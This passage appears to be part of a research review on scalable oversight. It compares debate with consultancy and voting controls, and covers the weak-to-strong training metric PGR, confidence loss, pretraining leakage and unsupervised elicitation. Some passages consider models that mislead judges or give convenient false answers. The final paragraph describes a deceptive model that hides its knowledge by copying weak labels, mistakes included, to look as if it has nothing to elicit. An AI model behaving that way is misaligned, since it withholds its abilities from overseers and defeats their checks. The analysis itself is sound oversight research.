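The team concludes that debate's lead on the code problems is not due to extra computation. The first row supports this, since debate scored 0.833 with those models, nearly 12 points more than the doubled consultancy. The second row is little evidence either way, because debate had no lead over consultancy with that pair for extra computation to explain.

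Double consultancy, in the first row, is a weaker control than it looks. Each consultant writes and defends its own program, and the judge reads both and gives a verdict on each. In a debate, the judge reads two views of a single program. Double consultancy therefore matches the number of texts the strong model writes, but the judge still has only one side's account of each program. It tests whether generating more helps, not whether a second opinion on the same program does.

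The judge also has to assess two programs in one session, which may be why the small Qwen3-4B did significantly worse. That result depends partly on the measure, because macro-F1 here counts every verdict separately, so a doubled consultancy contributes two verdicts per problem. When the team measured accuracy per session instead, the changes were +0.4 and −2.4 points, and neither was significant.

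There are two other gaps. The runs seem to use the original judge prompt, under which the 35B judge did unusually badly on consultancies. A simpler prompt might raise the doubled score, as it raised the single one. The team also did not run the control on ARC-AGI-2, which had two of the three successful pairings, and leaves that to future work.

A closer match would keep the answer fixed and vary only what the second copy of the strong model does. That copy could write a second defence of the same program, so the judge would see as much text about the program as in a debate, all of it favourable. Alternatively, the judge could use the extra computation to read the answer several times and vote. If debate beat both versions, its lead would have to come from the criticism. The opening-only results make that the likely outcome on these code problems, but the test is still needed.

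### Voting with the same number of samples

Researchers ran into this problem earlier with "multi-agent debate", which aims to improve a model's answers and has no weak judge. Several copies of the model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and the majority answer becomes the final answer. Some early studies reported gains in mathematical reasoning and factual accuracy.

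Debate of this kind uses many responses per question, so a single response is an unfair baseline. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared debate with majority voting among independent answers. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, debate was no better than voting on reasoning tasks when both used the same number of responses.

Voting can produce large gains without any exchange of arguments. A model that gets a two-option question right 60% of the time will be right about 73% of the time by majority vote over nine independent samples. Real samples from one model are not independent, so the gain is usually smaller. In Bowman and colleagues' chat experiment, choosing among twenty samples raised the model's own score on QuALITY by almost eight points. An experimenter who compares a nine-response debate with one response may credit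 the debate with most of the gain from voting.

Counting responses was a reasonable way to match budgets in 2023. It is a poorer one for models that reason at length before they answer, because one response may contain a few hundred tokens of private reasoning or many thousands. A stricter comparison fixes the total cost of a verdict:

$$C = c_s\,G + c_r\,R + c_j\,J$$

Here $G$ is the cost of the tokens the strong models generate, $R$ is the cost of the tokens the judge reads, and $J$ is the cost of the tokens the judge writes. Suppose a token from the strong model costs ten times as much as one from the judge. A critic that uses 2,000 tokens then costs as much as 20,000 tokens of the judge's reasoning, which may be enough for the judge to check the answer several times. The useful comparison is between the judge with the critic and the judge with the extra checking.

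Huang and colleagues' result doesn't transfer directly to oversight. If a strong model has learned to give a convenient false answer, most of its copies will give that answer and it will win the vote, so voting doesn't help a supervisor who distrusts the model. Debate, unlike voting, rewards one copy for contradicting another. For oversight, the natural equal-compute baseline is therefore to spend the extra samples on the trusted judge. Khan and colleagues' voting experiment shows that this can work, but they added votes to a debate and didn't test replacing the debate with votes.

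### When only training uses the protocol

Supporters of debate reply that the cost per verdict is paid only during development. Many of them want to use debate for training, where the judge's verdict becomes a reward and the finished model then answers users without any debate. A laboratory might be willing to pay six times as much for a reward that doesn't teach its model to mislead.

The reply works against the complaint that debate is expensive to run, but it leaves open where the gain comes from. If the gain comes entirely from extra samples, the laboratory could get the same quality of reward by voting, which is much simpler to build and has no critic that might learn to mislead the judge.

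Training budgets are also limited. If all the texts cost the same, a laboratory could generate three answers, each with a single critique, for the cost of one full debate in Elasky and colleagues' protocol. On their code problems, a verdict on an answer and one critique would be about as accurate as a verdict on the full debate, so the shorter protocol would supply three times as many training examples of about the same quality.

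Elasky and colleagues don't extend that conclusion to training. Speeches that never change a verdict could still help a model that learns from them, for example by giving it a wider variety of attempts, and their experiment can't detect such benefits. Kenton and colleagues similarly suggest that extra rounds might become useful if debaters learn to attack what the opponent said in the previous round. Settling this would take training runs that differ only in the number of rounds.

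Length remains a confound in training even when cost doesn't matter. If the judge prefers longer arguments, training teaches the model to write more, even when the extra text adds nothing. Google DeepMind limited its critic's word count in response to this problem.

The reply is weakest when the judges are people. Michael and colleagues penalized each round because supervisors have limited time and attention, and a person who provides training rewards spends that time on every transcript. If people judge as well from one critical message as Elasky and colleagues' model judges do, they could skip most of the reading. There is less evidence for people, and some of it points the other way, since nearly half the judges Khan and colleagues surveyed wanted more rounds.

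## Weak-to-strong training and what the strong model already knew

Weak-to-strong training has no transcript, so hidden passages and word limits can't inflate its results, but the strong model's own knowledge can. Judges who already knew the answers also scored higher, and judges could gain accuracy from a consultant that was free to choose its own answer. The strong model is meant to know more than its supervisor, so an experimenter has to work out how much of the strong model's final score came from the supervisor's labels.

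### The 2023 experiment

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The team's "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small member of this family, not GPT-2 itself. For text tasks, the team split each dataset in half, fine-tuned the weak supervisor on the true labels of the first half and had it label the second with probabilities, such as an 80% chance that an answer is correct. The strong student was trained on these labels, and the "strong ceiling" was a copy of the same large model trained on true labels.

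The team repeated this for chess and for reward modelling (predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred). The table shows how much of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling the student closed.

| Task | What the model predicts | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 public text datasets | Yes or no, for example whether an answer is correct | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
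| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs close in size |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Which reply a person preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, even though training rewarded them for copying the supervisor. Larger students closed more of the gap on text tasks but less of it in chess.

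The team then found a different improvement for each task. In chess, it put two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the student, and each model labelled puzzles for the next. For reward modelling, it first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without using people's preferences between replies, which closed a further 10% to 20% of the gap. On the text tasks, it added a "confidence loss", which rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap closed from about 25% to nearly 80%. No method helped on every task. For example, the intermediate models made no difference in reward modelling.

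### What the recovered gap measures

The team calls the share of the gap that the student closes the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 70%, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%. The PGR is (80 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.5. Now suppose the strong model scores 82% with a one-line instruction and no training on weak labels. Training on those labels then produced a score two points lower than prompting did. The PGR is still 0.5 because the formula leaves out the prompted score, so it can make weak labels look half as good as true ones even when they added nothing.

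Other choices can move the number too. The figures below are invented.

| Change to the experiment | Weak | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 80% | 90% | 0.50 |
| The ceiling model is badly trained | 70% | 80% | 85% | 0.67 |
| The weak supervisor is worse | 60% | 76% | 90% | 0.53 |
| True labels decide when the student's training stops | 70% | 82% | 90% | 0.60 |
| The large model can barely learn the task | 70% | 52% | 55% | 1.20 |

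In the third row, a worse supervisor produces a worse student but a higher PGR. In the last row, the student is 18 points worse than its supervisor, but the ceiling is also below the supervisor, so both differences are negative and their ratio gives a PGR above 1. PGR is meaningful only when the ceiling is clearly above the supervisor.

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) illustrate the supervisor's effect by training the same student, the open model Qwen-14B, with two supervisors of different strength. The figures are for ordinary fine-tuning on SciQ, a set of science questions, and CosmosQA, a set of commonsense reading questions.

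| Dataset | Supervisor | Weak | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 46% |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 45% |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67.2% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 21% |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 79.1% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 21% |

On each dataset, the two students' accuracies are about ten points apart, but their PGRs are nearly the same. Readers therefore need the three accuracies as well as the PGR to judge how good the trained model is.

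Burns and colleagues avoided some of these problems. In reward modelling, the extra text-prediction step also improved models trained on true labels, so the team used it for the ceiling as well. Otherwise, the PGR would have been too high. On some text datasets, however, larger models did worse even with true labels, which lowers the ceiling. The team reports the median across datasets, which limits the effect of a few unusual ceilings.

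In their main results, they stopped training early on the text tasks, but not in chess or reward modelling. They chose the stopping point by the student's agreement with held-out weak labels, which a real supervisor could also measure. Separately, they tested using the true test labels to choose when to stop. This raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling. On the text tasks, PGR was 15 points higher than at the end of training and 10 points higher than with weak-label stopping. They call this cheating and don't count it as a method, but their most favourable reward-modelling figure, a PGR of about 30% to 40%, depends on it.

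True labels affected the main results more subtly. The team checked its methods against the answers many times during development. It kept GPT-4 out of the tuning and tuned on only 8 of the 22 text datasets, which protects the settings within each method. But the team also used true accuracy to pick a different best method for each kind of task, and a supervisor without an answer key wouldn't know which to pick.

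The choice matters. When Lang and colleagues used GPT-2 as the supervisor, the confidence loss raised PGR from 46% to 61% on SciQ. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it lowered PGR from 4% to −11%, so the student did worse than GPT-2.

### Asking the strong model directly

Burns and colleagues tested prompting on seven of the text tasks. In zero-shot prompting, the model sees only an instruction, such as to respond with 1 if the answer to a science question is correct and 0 if it isn't. In five-shot prompting, it also sees five labelled examples. Both methods did poorly with most model sizes but much better with the largest. On many tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples as with fine-tuning on true labels. The team concludes that very large models' knowledge of these tasks is fairly easy to draw out.

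Accuracy fell when the five examples had weak labels instead. Even so, for the largest students, prompting with five weakly labeled examples matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on a whole dataset of them. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than both. If five labels work as well as thousands, the model probably learns little from them beyond which task it is doing.

In chess, some students trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model prompted without a supervisor. The models' original training data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, written as lists of moves, and the puzzles used the same format, so a model could suggest a move with no further training. The weak labels therefore harmed these students, although their PGR was close to zero, which suggests that the labels had no effect.

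A small change to the formula would show this. Let $W$, $S$ and $C$ be the weak, student and ceiling scores, and let $P$ be the strong model's score with no weak labels:

$$\text{Adjusted PGR} = \frac{S - B}{C - B}, \qquad B = \max(W, P)$$

With scores of 70%, 80% and 90% and a prompted score of 82%, the adjusted figure is (80 − 82) / (90 − 82) = −0.25. If the prompted score were 76%, it would be 4/14, or about 0.29. $P$ depends on how much effort goes into the prompt, so a careless prompt makes the weak labels look useful, just as a poor judge prompt inflated debate's lead in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

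### Training on the student's own answers

The confidence loss produced the most quoted result in the 2023 paper, and the way it works raises the same question about the source of the gain. In ordinary fine-tuning, the student's target for each example is the weak label. With the confidence loss, the target is a mixture:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat{f}_t(x)$$

Here $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's probability that the answer is "yes", and $\hat{f}_t(x)$ is the student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. If the supervisor gives "yes" a 30% chance but the student favours "yes", then with $\alpha$ at 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. The student is therefore trained towards "yes", even though the supervisor favoured "no".

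For most of its training, the largest student gives three times as much weight to its own answers as to the weak labels. The method works because the student's answers are often better than those labels. An obvious control is to raise $\alpha$ further, or to replace the weak labels with the strong model's own prompted answers, and check whether the score falls. If it doesn't, the 80% figure reflects self-training rather than supervision.

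The rounding also relies on the team having balanced its datasets to contain equal numbers of each answer. The cut-off for "yes" moves so that exactly half of each batch falls above it. Moving the cut-off usually made little difference, but it helped significantly in a few settings. A supervisor labelling code as safe or dangerous would seldom know in advance what share is dangerous, though the team says the share could be estimated from the weak labels.

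### Pretraining leakage

Burns and colleagues name pretraining leakage as one of two ways their setup may be too easy. They think their models had very probably seen questions like those in SciQ during pretraining, for example on online forums. A future model may have abilities that no person has written down, perhaps learned through reinforcement learning, and weak labels may not bring these out as easily.

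Leakage might also help explain why reward modelling went so badly. The internet contains many science questions with answers, but few records of which reply ChatGPT's raters would prefer. This is a guess, because the team lists why results differ between the two kinds of task as an open question, and the tasks differ in several other ways.

To test whether the method can work without leakage, the team used image models. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were built on two DINO models, which had learned from images without labels and so had never seen the names of the categories they would have to predict. The team froze each DINO model, trained a linear classifier on top of it using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images, and tested the result on another 10,000.

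| Model | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (supervisor) | 56.6% | |
| Smaller DINO model, AlexNet's labels | 60.7% | 57.8% |
| Smaller DINO model, true labels | 63.7% | |
| Larger DINO model, AlexNet's labels | 64.2% | 41.5% |
| Larger DINO model, true labels | 74.9% | |

Both students beat AlexNet, and nobody could have prompted either of them for the answer. This is the cleanest evidence in the paper that weak labels can draw out something the student had never seen in labelled form. It covers one supervisor and two students on one dataset. The categories are also ordinary objects that people recognise easily, so the result rules out leaked labels without showing that the method works for superhuman knowledge. (The larger model has the better student and the lower PGR.)

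### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

The second weakness concerns imitation. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes, so a model trained on human labels might simply learn to predict the human labeller. The 2023 students were not similarly good at predicting small language models, and larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones did.

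The team tested an extreme case by adding a sentence to every question that said whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct. The student could imitate its supervisor perfectly by reading that sentence. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05, an average over tasks whose results varied a lot.

A related experiment shows that part of a student's gain may need little prior knowledge of the task. The team made two equally accurate sets of labels for SciQ. The mistakes in the first set came from a simpler classifier whose reasoning the student could reproduce exactly, and those in the second came from flipping correct labels at random. Students barely improved on the first set and improved a great deal on the second.

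A student's gain over its supervisor doesn't prove hidden knowledge either, because the student may have averaged out random mistakes. Suppose a supervisor mislabels 30% of examples at random, and the student can tell that nine examples should have the same label. The majority label among the nine is right about 90% of the time, so the student can beat a supervisor that is right 70% of the time without knowing any of the answers beforehand. Real supervisors make systematic mistakes, which don't average out this way, but some of their errors may be close to random.

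Both stated weaknesses inflate the result. A model that can easily imitate people, and whose best knowledge is latent, would probably show a lower PGR than the 2023 student models did.

### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

Theorists have tried to predict when a student will beat its supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied students that predict a number, such as how well a molecule dissolves. They define the misfit as the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the weak labels. Under their assumptions,

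$$\text{student's error} \le \text{weak supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

Misfit measures how much the student disagrees with its supervisor after training. If the supervisor's average squared error is 1.0 and the misfit is 0.3, the student's error is at most 0.7, so a larger misfit means a larger guaranteed improvement.

The proof is geometric. Each possible set of predictions is a point in space, and the student can reach only some of these points. Training moves the student to the reachable point nearest the weak labels. If the true answers are also reachable, and the reachable region is convex (it has no dents or holes), then that point is always closer to the truth than the weak labels are. The inequality follows from a version of Pythagoras's theorem.

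The theory's important assumption is that fine-tuning can reach the true answers. In the theory, fine-tuning adjusts only a simple final layer on top of what the model learned in pretraining, so it can reach them only if pretraining has already organised the data in the right way. Weak labels can then move the student in roughly the right direction, and the student doesn't learn the parts of the labels that it can't express. The theorem supports the view that the student's own representation produces the gain, because it assumes that representation is good.

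Charikar and colleagues tested the rule on artificial data and on three datasets of molecular properties, and report that the gain closely matches the misfit. The match is looser on Lipop, the dataset for which their main text gives full figures. Every student's gain there was smaller than its misfit, by between 0.04 and 0.17, and the shortfall was generally larger for students of more accurate supervisors. The version of the theorem for finite data allows for such shortfalls. The rule was still useful for choosing between eight students trained by different supervisors, because the student with the lowest value of weak error minus misfit also had the lowest true error.

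A developer can measure misfit without the true answers, which makes it attractive for oversight, but disagreement alone doesn't show which model is right. When the team had the stronger model supervise the weaker one, the misfit matched the student's loss in accuracy. The same happened when they gave both models very little pretraining data, because the larger model then learned the worse representation. A developer therefore needs other evidence that the student's representation is better. The theorem also doesn't cover classification, the type of task used for most of the 2023 results.

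### Students with less pretraining

If the student's knowledge comes from pretraining, a student with less pretraining should gain less. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved throughout pretraining. The students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, both open models, and the supervisors were smaller related models with about a billion parameters. The tasks were predicting which replies are more helpful and which are more harmless.

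Early checkpoints, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, failed to beat the supervisor. Accuracy then rose past the supervisor's, levelled off and fluctuated. This is one of the better controls in the literature because the labels and supervisor stayed the same and only the amount of pretraining changed.

The team also measured how well a linear classifier could read the right answer from each checkpoint's internal activations. This closely predicted the student's later accuracy, with an $R^2$ of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness, and did so better than the usual measure of pretraining progress. The experiment's design partly explains the correlation. The student was itself a linear layer on top of a frozen checkpoint, so a linear classifier trained on true labels is more or less the strong ceiling. A frozen student also can't learn new features from its labels, which makes pretraining important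 by design. A student that could change all its layers might depend on pretraining less.

They prove that, on a sufficiently hard task, a model that starts from random values fails to learn even from true labels, so its ceiling falls below the weak supervisor's score and nothing can be recovered. Pretraining helps by starting the model near enough to the right answer for weak labels to pull it closer. The proof uses artificial data and represents pretraining by a simple statistical procedure, finding the direction in which the data vary most. Because other theorists have proved weak-to-strong gains without pretraining in special settings, they limit their claim to language models.

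Neither the experiment nor the proof separates general knowledge from leakage. A late checkpoint has learned more about language than an early one, and has also been trained on more discussions of what makes a reply helpful. Separating the two would require pretraining a model on data that excludes the task, as DINO's training in effect did for labelled images.

A weaker model can also help during pretraining. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) describes students that learned partly from a smaller model's predictions, with teacher and student both trained on 50 billion tokens. The smaller teachers improved the students' accuracy on later tasks and on unfamiliar kinds of text. They helped less on the kind of text the models had trained on, where every smaller teacher made the largest student worse. The design is useful because it measures improvement against what the student achieves without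 the teacher, rather than against the teacher's own score.

### A direction the model has not yet found

"Already knew" can mean that the model would give the right answer if asked, or only that pretraining has made the answer easy to learn. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) formalizes the second meaning for small networks that learn to predict rewards. Each task corresponds to one direction in a $d$-dimensional space. The strong model has already learned a smaller, $s$-dimensional region that contains the direction, but not the direction itself. It then generates its own examples, mostly from that region, and learns the direction from the weak model's scores.

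They prove that this takes about $s^{3/2}$ examples, or about 1,000 when $d$ is 10,000 and $s$ is 100, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. Learning such a direction with no prior knowledge takes at least about $d$ examples, which is 10,000 here. Training with weak labels also leaves the model's other abilities mostly intact, while ordinary fine-tuning on true labels can erase those that resemble the target task.

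This suggests a test that experimenters could use. If a student learns a task from far fewer labels than a beginner would need, it must already have had most of the knowledge. The student still needed the labels to find the direction.

The theorem guarantees only that the student's error on the target task will be roughly as low as the weak model's, so it does not show the student surpassing its supervisor. The benefits it establishes are faster learning and less forgetting. Awano and Suzuki checked their results only on artificial data.

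### Training with no supervisor

A prompted baseline may be too weak, because one prompt can fail to draw out an answer that further training would elicit. A stronger control trains the student without the supervisor. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by Wen and colleagues, describes a method that could be used for this control.

1. The pretrained model labels a set of unlabelled questions itself.
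2. A separate step removes contradictions, for example where the model has called two incompatible answers correct.
3. The experimenters divide the data into parts. For each part, they train a copy of the model on the other parts and let it relabel the part it hasn't seen.
4. They remove contradictions again, merge the new labels, train the model on them and repeat.

The result is a set of labels that predict one another well and are free of contradictions. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and several like it have matched fine-tuning on true labels. That summary is rather broad, since it includes debate, and in Khan and colleagues' experiments a judge reading a debate scored almost 17 points below one reading the story. But if the claim holds even approximately for Wen and colleagues' method on the tasks in the 2023 experiment, a student with no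 supervisor would have a PGR near 100%. Anyone reporting a PGR of 50% or 80% with a weak supervisor would then have to explain what the supervisor contributed.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* also traces the supervision in such methods to the text used in pretraining, although the training step itself uses no labels. Consistent labels are the easiest for the pretrained model to describe, and favoring them guards against overfitting when there are few true labels.

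However, consistency alone can't always identify the right answers. A model may have one coherent view of which answers sound convincing and another of which are true, and nothing in the procedure specifies which of the two the developer wants. Weak labels can indicate this, even if they are often wrong. Comparing a student trained only on its own consistent labels with one trained on weak labels would measure how much the weak labels help.

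### What the two models know between them

Another control is to compare results on individual questions instead of averages. Suppose the weak supervisor and the unsupervised strong model overlap as follows on a test of 100 questions.

| | Strong model right without labels | Strong model wrong without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor right | 62 | 8 |
| Weak supervisor wrong | 20 | 10 |

The supervisor answers 70 questions correctly and the strong model 82. A student that kept everything either model knew would score 90, including 20 questions that only the strong model got right and 8 that only the supervisor did. If the trained student gets the 20 right but not the 8, it has learned nothing from its supervisor. If it gets many of the 8 right, the supervisor's labels have taught it something. Two students with the same overall score can differ greatly in how many of the 8 they get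 right.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) proposes a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap, correcting for the agreement that any two accurate models would show by chance. For example, two models that are each right 80% of the time on two-option questions would agree on 68% of them if their errors were unrelated. If they agree on 90%, they are (90 − 68) / (100 − 68), or about 69%, of the way from chance to complete agreement.

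The team found that complementary knowledge is crucial to weak-to-strong gains, so a student gains more when it and its supervisor know different things. The difference could be things only the student knows or things only the supervisor knows. Only the second would show that the labels taught the student anything, and the table above separates the two cases.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) treats the similarity of the two models' internal representations as a key quantity controlling the weak-to-strong gain. In its example, the models must tell cows from camels, which usually appear against different backgrounds. A strong model that learned the animals' habitats in pretraining can represent a typical picture simply, while a weaker model needs a more complicated representation, so the two learn different things from the same examples.

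### Filtering by what the student knows

If weak labels can mislead a strong model that already knows the answer, one remedy is to use them only where it doesn't. Lang and colleagues train the strong model to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. Where the estimate is above 80%, the model trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions.

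With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, this raised PGR from 45% to 71% on SciQ, from 18% to 41% on BoolQ, and from 21% to 45% on CosmosQA. When the team removed the part that uses the student's estimate of its own knowledge, PGR on CosmosQA fell back to 21%, so all of the gain there depended on that part. PGR on SciQ was still 63%, so most of the gain there did not depend on it.

The filter still needs some true labels. To learn which questions it can answer, the model has to see its own answers marked, and the team used answer keys from other datasets for this. The filter worked about equally well whether those keys came from commonsense, science or reading questions, which is encouraging. But ordinary fine-tuning had no such help, and a developer would need reliable answers to some set of questions before using the method.

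The main comparisons also lack a student trained only on its own answers, including the uncertain ones. Comparing against that student would show whether the weak labels still help once the strong model labels the questions it knows. The experiment comes closer than most to measuring this because it already separates those questions from the ones the strong model is unsure about.

### Drawing out knowledge as the aim

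Burns and colleagues respond to the objection that the student already knew the answers by saying that the supervisor is there to draw out what the student already knows rather than teach it new abilities. A model that writes complicated code probably has some idea whether the code does what the user asked, and a developer needs a way to make it report that. On this view, the method is supposed to use the student's prior knowledge, and a high PGR means it did so well.

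This answers the objection if the claim is that weak labels can elicit knowledge from a strong model. The image experiment supports that claim, because the DINO models couldn't name any category until labels connected their representations to the names. A model can need labels even when they supply little information, because they identify which of the many things it knows the developer is asking about.

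The reply fails where the strong model does as well without the weak labels. Some chess students scored below the same model without a supervisor, so their labels hadn't elicited anything. If a prompt or the model's own consistent labels do as well as weak supervision on a text task, the task was easy to elicit. That may be good news for a developer, but it gives no reason to trust weak labels on a harder task.

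The team argues against treating prompting as the decisive baseline. A prompted base model predicts the likely continuation of human text, while fine-tuning may push the model to use whatever it knows, including things people don't write. Prompting would then do well on today's benchmarks, because people have written about these tasks, but fall behind fine-tuning on superhuman tasks. The team calls this a conjecture, and its experiments don't test it. Repeating the prompting comparison on tasks that were absent from pretraining, but that a student can still learn to solve, could test it.

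Even a successful test would not cover a model that knows the answer and has a reason to hide it, which is the case that motivates much of scalable oversight. The team's plan for using these methods assumes that a pretrained model won't be deceptive before fine-tuning begins. The students in its experiments presumably had no reason to hide what they knew, so their gains are weak evidence about a model that does. A model that withheld its knowledge could copy the weak labels exactly, mistakes included, and its PGR would be zero, the same as for a model with nothing to elicit.
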